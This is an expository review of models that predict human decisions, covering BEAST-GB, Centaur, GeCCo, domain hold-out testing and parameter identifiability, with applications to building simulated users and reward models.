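Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, combined the two approaches in a model they later extended and named BEAST-GB. It builds on BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), which simulates thousands of people choosing between two gambles for each problem. Each simulated person compares the gambles by adding together their average payoffs, the results of a few imagined draws and some random noise. The imagined draws can be biased, for example by treating all outcomes as equally likely or by assuming the worst.

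The "GB" stands for gradient boosting, a method that builds a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. The trees receive the prizes and probabilities, along with two kinds of input from theory. The first is individual psychological features, such as the probability that one gamble will pay more than the other. The second is BEAST's prediction of how many people will choose each gamble, made without refitting BEAST to the new data.

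Theory constrains predictions less in BEAST-GB than in an ordinary neural reward model, where the Bradley-Terry formula determines how scores become choices. It supplies inputs that BEAST-GB's trees can use, correct or leave out. A mistaken theory therefore harms the predictions less, but the theory also can't prevent an absurd prediction.

The model won a 2018 competition in which the organisers kept 60 problems secret until all 20 entries were in. An observer would need to see about 24 people's choices to predict the next person's choice better than the model did. A purely psychological variant of BEAST came second with a figure of about 23, which was not significantly different from the winner's. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth, with a figure of about 15. Entrants had little training data, only 210 problems.

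For larger datasets, Plonsky and colleagues report completeness, which measures how far a model gets from random guessing to the best possible prediction:

completeness = (error of guessing − error of model) / (error of guessing − unavoidable error)

Some error is unavoidable because each observed choice rate is based on a limited sample of people. Even a perfect model would not match those rates exactly, so a completeness of 100% corresponds to the noise ceiling, the best accuracy that randomness in the responses allows.

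| Dataset | Original BEAST | BEAST-GB |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 competition | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| choices13k | 65.8% | 96.2% |
| HAB22, a collection of 15 experiments | 36% | 94.8% |

On choices13k, the unconstrained network of Peterson and colleagues reached only about 88%, roughly the same as a version of BEAST refitted to that dataset. With a large training set, removing BEAST's prediction from BEAST-GB made little difference on choices13k, but removing the psychological features increased the error. The trees therefore did not learn everything those features provide, even from thousands of problems.

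HAB22 shows how a theory can help even when its own predictions are poor. The original BEAST gives too much weight to average payoffs for these experiments, so its predicted percentages are far off, but it still ranks the problems fairly well by how many people will choose a given gamble (the rank correlation is 0.82). The trees can turn a good ranking into good percentages. A builder should not conclude too much from the jump from 36% to 94.8%, because a version of prospect theory fitted to HAB22 reached 93.8% without any machine learning.

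To test transfer, Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the experiments and predicted the remaining one, with none of its participants or problems in the training data. Average completeness was 85.3%, so the share of avoidable error that remained rose from about 5% to about 15%. Completeness varied between experiments with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so a buyer may not get the average result in a new setting.

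Some problems appeared in more than one experiment, so the choice rates observed for a problem in other experiments could serve as predictions for a new one. BEAST-GB's error was 10% lower than the error of these predictions, while none of the purely behavioural models outperformed them. A model can predict better than real observations because each observed rate includes random error from a small sample, while the model draws on patterns across many problems.

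This is good evidence for the combined design, but BEAST-GB learned from 14 varied experiments, while the black boxes in the main lottery study learned from one domain. Part of BEAST-GB's success may come from that variety rather than from the theory. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments, relies on variety much more.

### Holding out whole domains

Developers usually test a predictor by mixing all their records and setting aside a random tenth. Within the 44 lottery domains, the black boxes did better on this kind of test, but they were the riskier choice for a new domain. A random split puts records from the same people and the same kinds of case in both the training and test sets, so it can't measure how well a model predicts choices by new people or in new kinds of case. Holding out whole domains solves this problem.

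Suppose an airline has records of ten kinds of customer request and wants a simulated customer that also works for new kinds. It should train each candidate model on some kinds and test it on the others, then repeat this with different selections. If the airline is expanding abroad, it should hold out countries. In the 30-country study, theory either tied or clearly won on much the same answers, depending only on whether the researchers divided them by country or by lottery. When both the customers and the requests will change, the test data should contain customers and requests that both differ from those in the training data. For a poaching forecast, the held-out unit might be a season or a patrol area.

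The airline must also choose the model's settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, without using the held-out domains. Andrews and colleagues found that black boxes transferred worse when tuned on random rows within the training domain than with their default settings. If the airline has several training domains, it can set one aside for tuning.

The results should include the worst domains as well as the average. Retraining the model on each held-out domain and recording the error, as in the lottery study, also helps explain poor results. If the retrained model does just as badly, the customers in that domain are probably hard to predict with the available inputs. If it does much better, the original model transferred poorly, and a small amount of new data may fix that.

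Andrews and colleagues also worked out how much confidence such a test can justify. Suppose there are n domains, and the developer trains on r of them at a time and tests on each of the others. Take the error that a fraction τ of these tests stayed at or below. The probability that the error in a new domain will also stay at or below that level is at least:

τ · (n − r) / (n + 1)

With τ at 0.95, the guarantees are:

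| Domains available | Domains used for training | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 9 | 9% |

In the last row, which represents the common practice of training on all domains but one, the formula guarantees almost nothing about the next domain, though the real probability may be much higher than the minimum. This practice usually produces the best model, and the ten test results are still useful.

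The guarantee also assumes that the new domain comes from the same pool as the old ones. It would fail if the airline had logged only simple requests because staff handled the difficult ones by phone. Andrews and colleagues provide wider limits for when someone can bound how unusual the new domain might be, but an airline could rarely do so.

More records from the same domains do not strengthen the guarantee, because the formula uses the number of domains, not the number of records. Suppose the airline can collect 4,000 records and trains on one kind of request at a time. Collecting 2,000 records for each of two kinds gives a minimum probability of 32%. Collecting 200 for each of 20 kinds gives 86%, although each model then has fewer records to learn from.

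## Judging general-purpose models trained on many experiments

A builder who has no good theory of the people being modeled can train on varied data instead. Centaur is a single model trained on data from 160 experiments, so it takes this approach much further than the lottery models did.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model. They first assembled a dataset, Psych-101, which records 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in experiments on memory, gambling, learning and planning. They transcribed each experiment by hand, so that each participant's session became one long document with the instructions, what the person saw, each choice they made and any feedback.

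Training then adjusted the model to predict only the choices in the document. The team kept Llama's own parameters fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, which it trained for about five days on one graphics processor. Centaur is a black box because no part of its structure comes from psychology.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks that differed from its training data to varying degrees. The most similar test used new participants in experiments from the training data. They also tried a planning game with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and a slot-machine game with three options, when the most similar game in the training data had two. The least similar test used logic questions based on the US law school admission test, a subject they had deliberately kept out of Psych-101. The scores below are average log penalties, the same measure used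 in reward-model training, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A penalty of 0.44 means the model gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and a penalty of 0.56 means about 57%. On new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

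Some of these wins were over weak baselines. The cognitive model, which Binz and colleagues had fitted to the two-option game, scored 0.98 with three options, barely better than the ln 3, or about 1.10, expected from random guessing. In the test on new participants, each cognitive model used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur's predictions could also draw on a person's earlier choices. Researchers typically fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Only the logic questions came from an entirely new domain, and that test had no cognitive model to compare with Centaur.

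### Memory and mechanism

O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur simple tests of their own. According to the passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. With the right prompt, it also gave reaction times of one millisecond.

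A language model can look back at a list in its prompt, so reciting 256 digits doesn't really measure its memory. A person with the list on paper could do the same. *CogBattery* (2026), which ran memory tests on many language models, warns against treating such scores as estimates of capacity. Its results also suggest that capping the length of the list would not make the models perform like people. The models repeated nine-digit lists correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but repeated three digits backwards correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

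Unlimited recall can still make a test misleading. Suppose a bank's telephone assistant reads out a 16-digit reference number and asks for it again a minute later. A simulated customer with the whole call in its prompt may repeat the number perfectly, so the bank won't learn from the test that real customers can't remember it.

Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, trace such behaviour to Centaur's lack of even the most basic mechanistic constraints on human thought. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Wrong* that a mechanistic theory would rule some patterns out. No serious theory of memory, for example, lets memories become easier to retrieve as time passes, yet Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as any other if the data contained it. Centaur also has no account of how long a mental step takes. Binz and colleagues found that its uncertainty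 about a choice helps predict how long people took to make it, but they obtained that relationship by fitting a regression afterwards.

This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a less serious one to Centaur as a tool. Namazova and colleagues compare a simulated participant to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes accurately without modelling how proteins fold. A simulated user that behaved realistically could be just as useful without modelling how the mind works. But the buyer would have to test whether its behaviour was realistic, because nothing in the model's design rules out inhuman behaviour.

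### An order to press J

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur follows a task's instructions at all. They took the four tasks on which it predicts people best and replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. (SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI's Ability to Think Like Humans?* misquotes the order as "Please choose option A".) Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the real instructions better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding left only a string of past choices in the prompt, Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the tasks.

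Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. But Centaur did significantly better with the original prompts on every task, so it was making some use of the rest of the text. The test is also a little unfair as a test of a predictor, because the instruction to press J was followed by the record of a real person pressing other keys. Anyone trying to guess that person's next move would sensibly go by the record.

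A simulated user is different because its builder controls it through instructions. The builder might instruct it to pay no more than $50, while the conversation so far resembles thousands of others in which customers paid more. A model that gives most weight to the conversation may then agree to pay $80, and the test will overrate a pushy sales agent.

### Predicting a choice and generating a session

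The scores so far come from predicting one choice at a time. Before each prediction, the model receives a record of everything the person did up to that point. If it gets a choice wrong, the next prediction is still based on what the person actually did.

A simulated user gets no such correction, because it generates the whole session and bases each move on its own earlier ones. If 2% of its moves are ones that no person would make, about a third of 20-turn sessions will contain at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The rest of each of those sessions will then be based on a history that no real person would produce.

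Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot machines. One pays out on 80% of plays and the other on 20%, and these rates swap after 50 plays. Suppose a person plays the first machine 53 times, notices the change and plays the second for the remaining 47. A model that always predicts the person will repeat their last choice is right on 98 of the 99 plays after the first one. If the model instead plays by itself, repeating its own last choice 98 times in 99, it has about a 10% chance of leaving the first machine during the ten plays after the swap. The chance is the same in any other ten plays, because rewards don't affect its choices.

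Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in this task better than untuned Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less to the swap. In some runs it never left the first machine, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The experiment shows that Centaur responded poorly to rewards, but it doesn't show how far Centaur was from human play, because the players it had to match were simulated learners.

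The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, people make either one or six free choices between two slot machines. They explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a specialised model, but the sessions it generated did not show this effect. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, players work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did. A specialised model was better at both predicting people's choices and generating human-like ones.

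The horizon result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who also let Centaur generate its own sessions in that task and found them human-like. But Binz and colleagues compared average reward (54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people) and a measure of how strongly players seek information, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine at each point in the session. A model can match people's average reward and still miss the pattern the task was designed to reveal.

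In Binz and colleagues' study, Centaur passed a harder test in a planning game, where its simulated players showed much the same mixture of strategies as human players. A simulator that matches only the average length of a conversation is not enough for a release decision that depends on when customers give up.

### Familiar and new experiments

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) investigated how much of Centaur's accuracy comes from its size. They trained fourteen smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Some could not take a whole session as input, so the main comparison uses eight models that could accept equally long prompts.

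| | Familiar experiments, new participants | 18 new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Range of penalties for the eight matched models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Best untuned model in the study | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Trained models that beat it, out of 14 | 14 | 3 |

Model size hardly affected scores on familiar experiments. The researchers' 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524, in the middle of the same narrow range. The range was almost nine times as wide on new experiments, where the largest model in each family was clearly the best. A buyer who tested these models only on new participants in familiar experiments would see no reason to choose a larger one.

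The last row suggests that for a new kind of task, a larger general-purpose model may be a better choice than a small specialised one. It doesn't show that training on psychology experiments made any particular model worse, because the best untuned model had 14 billion parameters and most of the trained models were much smaller. Oh and Gobet started from models without chat training, and they cite later work by Binz and colleagues which found that chat training makes language models less like people. That is a reason for caution when building a simulated user on a commercial chat model.

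Adding more participants would help little, since each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. Oh and Gobet expect that adding more kinds of experiment would help more, but they could not measure this because every subset of the data covered all 160 experiments.

They also tested the claim that these models take a shortcut. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had raised the possibility that Centaur mostly continues patterns in a person's past choices. At the extreme, those choices would contain everything the model uses, and it could ignore the rest of the prompt. Oh and Gobet removed information in stages and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

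retention = (ln k − penalty with altered prompt) / (ln k − penalty with full prompt)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the penalty for guessing, which is about 0.69 with two options. If the model's penalty rises from 0.50 to 0.60 when information is missing, retention is about 0.48. A retention of zero means the model does no better than guessing when information is missing.

| What remains in the prompt | Retention | Share of the total loss |
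|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 | 12.5% |
| Past choices, with placeholders such as "some points" for stimuli and feedback | −0.12 | 75.7% |
| Past choices only | −0.26 | 11.7% |

Masking the stimuli and feedback accounts for 75.7% of the total fall from 1.00 to −0.26. Oh and Gobet describe this less exactly, as destroying 75.7% of learned information. They altered prompts from 32 experiments, but these averages cover 27 because they left out five with mixed or continuous answer formats.

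The models did worse than guessing on average when given only past choices, so the extreme shortcut claim is false for them. Oh and Gobet repeated two of Xie and Zhu's tasks and the result held up on both, so some experiments do allow the shortcut. The size of the loss is harder to interpret. A model scores below chance when it is confidently wrong, and these models had never trained on prompts full of placeholders, so some of the loss may come from the strange wording rather than the missing information.

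The small loss from removing instructions agrees with Liu and Ding. These models depend heavily on what happened in each trial and much less on the task description. That works for familiar experiments, where the trials make the task obvious, but it is a weakness in a simulated user, because the builder may have only the instructions to describe a new situation.

### Using a black box to find what a theory misses

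An accurate black box can help someone who wants a readable model. If the black box correctly predicts choices that a theory gets wrong, those choices were not just noise, and the theory is missing something. The black box's accuracy is an estimate of the noise ceiling. Researchers call comparing a theory with a black box in this way scientific regret minimization.

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with a simple rule on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product positively or negatively. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the rule from the records: people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The rule scored 181.7 on AIC, a measure of misfit that also penalises extra parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better).

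The researchers then examined the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. The choices it predicted well and the rule missed all followed one pattern. People had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because, it seemed, a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the either-or rule with a blend:

score = σ · (x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.125x₄) + (1 − σ) · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

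The variable x₁ is 1 if the most reliable expert liked the product and 0 otherwise, and x₂ onwards record the other experts' opinions in the same way, in decreasing order of reliability. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, is how much a person favours the reliable experts. Suppose only the top expert likes product A, and only the bottom two like product B. A scores 1 whatever σ is, and B scores 2 − 1.625σ, so a person with σ above about 0.62 leans towards A. The blend scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and an auditor can check its formula by hand.

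Binz and colleagues used the same participants to find the pattern and to score the new rule, so a new sample would be a fairer test. A new sample becomes more important when software revises the theory. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) gives the poorly predicted choices and the theory's code to a reasoning model, which rewrites the theory and can repeat the process many times.

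An airline could use the same method on a hand-written rule for when customers lose patience. It would train a black box on its logs and look for conversations where the black box predicts much better than the rule. But the black box would have to be reliable for those conversations. Similarly, Oh and Gobet trust their models as noise ceilings only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

### Theories written by a language model

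*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) presents GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes the whole theory as a short computer program. GeCCo gives the language model a description of an experiment, some participants' choices and a template for the code. In each round, the language model writes three candidate programs. Ordinary optimisation software fits their parameters to other participants' data, and the best program so far goes into the next prompt as feedback. After ten rounds, the best program is tested on data from a third set of participants. The scores below use BIC, another measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters.

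| Task | Best published model | Best GeCCo program |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between rated products | 52.0 | 39.4 |
| Learning from rewards | 85.2 | 78.0 |
| Planning two steps ahead | 437.4 | 432.5 |
| Learning with a memory load | 275.2 | 267.3 |

The difference on the planning task was not statistically significant. All four are laboratory tasks, and Rmus and colleagues say the method still needs testing on more natural behaviour.

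The first task is the experiment with the four experts again. GeCCo's program multiplies each rating by the expert's reliability and by a discount d that shrinks with every step down the list:

score = v₁x₁ + v₂d·x₂ + v₃d²·x₃ + v₄d³·x₄

With reliabilities v of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and a discount d, product A from the earlier example scores 0.9 and product B scores 0.7d² + 0.6d³. A person with d below about 0.86 prefers A. The best published model needed four fitted weights to cover the same range of strategies, while this program needs only d.

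Rmus and colleagues also used Centaur's accuracy as a stand-in for the noise ceiling. On the reward-learning task, GeCCo's program had an average penalty of 26.2 per participant, compared with 53.6 for Centaur, so Centaur's accuracy was far below the ceiling. Part of the gap may exist because GeCCo's evaluation fits the program's parameters to the test data. Still, a builder who relied on Centaur's score might have stopped improving a theory much too early.

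Because the programs are readable, a reviewer can find mistakes in them. In the planning task, each first move leads to one of two places, and GeCCo's program is supposed to learn how likely each one is. In the printed code, reaching a place raises its probability, but the code never lowers the other place's probability. If both start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, one move changes them to 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to more than 1. The program's predicted probabilities for people's choices still add up to 1, so the mistake does not invalidate its score. But anyone who read the 0.6 and 0.5 as a person's beliefs about the game would be misled.

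GeCCo lets the language model write the code that calculates the score, so other mistakes could corrupt the score itself. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which compares GeCCo with a newer system called DisCo, therefore checks that each program's probabilities agree with the score the program reports. Its BIC comparison excludes winning programs that fail the checks.

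A program can pass such checks and still describe the wrong process. The blend with σ and the discount d are different accounts of how people weigh the same four experts, and both fit well. In the memory task, people learn more slowly with six things to learn than with three. The standard theory attributes much of this to an overloaded working memory, while GeCCo's program models it as a change in how fast people learn from rewards. A designer might respond to the first explanation by showing users a written reminder and to the second by giving them more practice.

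## Checking whether data can determine the model's parameters

When two theories both fit people's choices well, as the two accounts of the four experts did, a builder can use either to predict the next choice. But to learn what people value, or how they will react to a change, the builder needs a model whose parameters are identifiable.

Identifiability can fail in two ways. A model is structurally non-identifiable if different parameter values predict exactly the same data. In that case, collecting more of the same data cannot help. A model is practically non-identifiable if the values predict different data but the available sample is too small or too narrow to distinguish them.

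### Different judges, identical choices

Some models of choice add a consistency parameter β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

A judge with a reward gap of 1.2 and a β of 1 picks A about 77% of the time. Doubling the gap to 2.4 and halving β to 0.5 gives the same 77%. The same rescaling works for every pair of answers, so no number of choices can determine the two parameters separately. An ordinary reward model avoids the problem by fixing β at 1.

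That convention is harmless for ranking one person's answers, because doubling every score leaves the order unchanged, but it matters when a builder averages over people. Suppose β is 1 for everyone, 70% of judges slightly prefer A (a gap of 1) and 30% strongly prefer B (a gap of 4). A wins about 52% of the pooled choices, so a single reward model gives A the higher score. The average gap, however, favours B by 0.5.

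Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover the average by also using how long each judge takes. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence drifts towards one answer at a rate v until it reaches a threshold at distance b. The rate reflects how much better one answer seems, and the threshold reflects the judge's caution. The probability of choosing A is sigmoid(2bv), so choices reveal only the product of b and v. The average response time is different:

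average time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

With v = 0.6 and b = 1, the judge picks A in 77% of cases and takes 0.90 time units on average. With v = 1.2 and b = 0.5, the judge still picks A in 77% of cases but takes 0.22 time units on average. Recording decision times as well as choices makes the parameters identifiable.

This solution depends on the drift-diffusion model being right and, in the main version, on all judges sharing the same threshold. For real data, Echenique and colleagues used an experiment on choices over time, because standard datasets of judgments about AI answers don't record response times. A builder would also have to allow for the time judges spend reading long answers.

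Now suppose that half the judges choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Overall, A gets 50% of the choices, just as it would from a single group of indifferent judges. It would also get 50% from judges who consider the answers tied but have to pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. Asking the same judge twice separates the opposed groups from the indifferent one:

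| Judges | Share choosing A | Two different judges disagree | One judge gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, at 90% and 10% | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| One group, at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The difference between the last two columns equals τ/2, where τ measures lasting disagreement between judges. It is the variance of the judges' average answers when each choice is coded as +1 or −1. The opposed groups average +0.8 and −0.8, so τ is 0.64 and the difference is 32 percentage points. The formula assumes that a judge's second answer is independent of the first. A judge who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have firmer views than they do. Repeating a question does not reveal ties, which can be detected only if judges have an option to abstain.

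Repeats make lasting disagreement structurally identifiable, but detecting it can still require an impractical amount of data. If one group chose A 55% of the time and the other 45%, a judge in either group would change answers in 49.5% of repeats, compared with 50% for an indifferent group. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 40,000 repeated pairs.

The right response to a 50% split depends on its cause. A developer might average out noise, personalise the assistant for groups with opposed preferences, or have it ask the user when neither answer is better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some judges have no preference or construct one on the spot. It also describes answers that only reflect faulty measurement, which developers can remedy by fixing the questionnaire or screening the annotators.

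Comparing more answers can help identify the groups if the builder assumes that each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model. With five answers, there are ten pairs and nine unknowns (four relative scores for each group and the groups' relative size), so the count no longer rules out a solution. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) calls such a model generically identifiable if recovery fails only for a set of parameter values with measure zero. For example, recovery fails when both groups have identical scores, because the choices then don't depend on the groups' sizes. Pairwise choices are not enough without an assumption about the form of each group's model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a result that identifying types of judge then requires rankings of at least three answers.

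*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that even a single group's scores are comparable only when a chain of comparisons connects the answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies this to reward models. If judges compare poems only with poems and computer code only with code, their choices contain no information about how a poem should score against a piece of code, though a neural reward model will still score both.

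### What people want and how they plan

The most general identifiability problem concerns values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and output the behaviour.

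More observation does not help, because the theorem applies even to an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. Each of these pairs reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Do what the person does, whatever the reward |
| 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
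| −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The exact opposite of what the person wants | Do what the person's real planner would do if the reward were reversed |

Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The first three pairs add only a few lines to that program. A sensible account also has to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what this person will pay for chocolate or wine, so its program is probably longer. A preference for simplicity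 would then favour the absurd accounts.

That last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. One commenter on the blog post *Learning human preferences* doubted it because preferences help people describe behaviour concisely. When hockey teams switch sides, for example, it is easier to say that each team still wants to score than to describe every player's new movements. The post's author agreed that this was worth investigating empirically. But even if a sensible account were the simplest, the last pair in the table would add only two minus signs to it, so simplicity could hardly distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

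Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example. Alice holds a very strong hand, which only one pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She matches his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

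Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would seem to settle the matter only if we assume she wants the same thing whether or not she knows them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what a person values or what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them. Looking inside the model of Alice doesn't remove the need for them. *Learning human preferences* points out that if a program has one module named "beliefs" and another named "preferences", someone could swap the labels without changing what the program does.

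People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A builder who relies on common sense about mistakes should therefore find out which people share it.

### Writing the mistakes into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows what a builder can infer after making such assumptions explicit. Its simulated people can hold false beliefs and be inconsistent over time. They value a reward U that arrives after a delay d at only U/(1 + kd) now, where k measures impatience.

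With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is available immediately and worth 100, while the $110 is a day away and worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Evans and colleagues call a person naive if they don't foresee this change of mind and sophisticated if they do.

In their main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. If she is naive, her behaviour suggests that she values the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop, which makes sense if she foresees the temptation.

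Evans and colleagues then considered someone who chose donuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of the 50 people they asked, 54% agreed, which is too close to an even split to be strong support. The 59% figure also depends on their prior assumptions and rises if they assume that very erratic behaviour is less likely.

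Evans and colleagues' work is a constructive reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but not a refutation. Their family of planners includes people who choose at random but nobody who aims for the worst outcome, so it excludes the reversed explanation from the start. The model also treats undiscounted value as what the person really wants. That is a normative assumption, and someone who thinks Alice's enjoyment of the donut should count in full could reject it.

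The model can learn from a detour that a simpler model would treat as an error, and it can give several explanations when the evidence is ambiguous. If Beth's detour takes her past a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. People who saw this version gave both explanations. A builder could test them by telling Beth that the shop is closed and seeing whether she still takes the detour.

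### A perfect fit with the wrong values

Process engineers test identifiability with a simple method called parameter recovery. They choose parameter values, simulate data from the model, fit the model to those data and check whether they get the original values back. Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland (2020), in *Identifiability and physical interpretability of hybrid, gray-box models*, did this for a valve that controls the flow from an oil well. Conditions were nearly ideal because the data contained no noise and came from the same model they were fitting.

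| Parameter | True value | Fitted from data alone | Fitted with priors | Prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil density | 760 | 979 | 777 | 800 |
| Water density | 1010 | 1302 | 1027 | 1025 |
| Molar mass of the gas | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| Discharge coefficient | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model fitted from data alone had zero prediction error, but most of its parameter values were wrong because errors in some parameters can offset errors in others, as with the reward gap and β. In the valve equation, raising the densities of all three fluids by 29% multiplies the flow by √1.29, or about 1.14, and a discharge coefficient of 0.88 cancels this almost exactly. When Hotvedt and colleagues fixed the coefficient at its true value, the fit recovered the other parameters. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true value, and fixing a parameter at a wrong value would bias the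 others.

They recommend priors instead, which penalise estimates that are far from a plausible value. The results in the table look much better, but a prior can hide that the data contributed nothing to an estimate. When they fitted the model to six real wells, the estimated water density was 1025 in every well, exactly the prior mean. An auditor should compare each estimate with its prior before treating it as a measurement.

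Hotvedt and colleagues also built a hybrid model, in which a neural network learned how the valve's opening affects the area available for flow. The equation multiplies this area by the discharge coefficient, so an area that is 10% too large can offset a coefficient that is about 9% too low. They folded the coefficient into the network, so the hybrid has no separate value for it. On the last three months of data from the six wells, the hybrid's median error was 9.1%, compared with 14.0% for the purely mechanistic model. But in some wells the learned area fell to zero, contrary to the expected physical trend. Those wells lacked measurements for part of the valve's range.

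This evidence comes from one oil field, and performance varied greatly between wells. A follow-up, *On gray-box modeling for virtual flow metering* (2021), tried five kinds of hybrid model on ten wells and found errors from 1.8% to 40.6%. It describes balancing physics and data as nontrivial.

The data may also fail to determine the parameters of a hybrid human model. Suppose a simulated customer has a named parameter for how much each question annoys them, plus a neural network that adds its own contribution to annoyance based on the conversation. Because the conversation includes the questions, the network may learn most of their effect and leave the named parameter near zero. A reviewer would then wrongly conclude that customers don't mind questions. The builder can reduce this risk by keeping the number of questions out of the network's input, or by penalising the network for effects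 that the named parameter could explain.

A named part of the model can also reproduce the effect of a missing one. In their 2016 simulations, Drop and colleagues generated data from an operator who responded both to the error on the screen and directly to the moving target. With a heavy penalty on complexity, the selected models had no direct response to the target. They fit about as well because their response to the error had changed in a way that reproduced the effect of the missing one.

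### Testing the model and the experiment

A builder should run the recovery test before collecting data, using the planned number of people and a realistic amount of noise. Repeating it with many random samples shows how much the estimates vary. If the test can't recover a parameter when the simulated people follow the model exactly, data from real people is unlikely to determine it, because they won't follow the model exactly.

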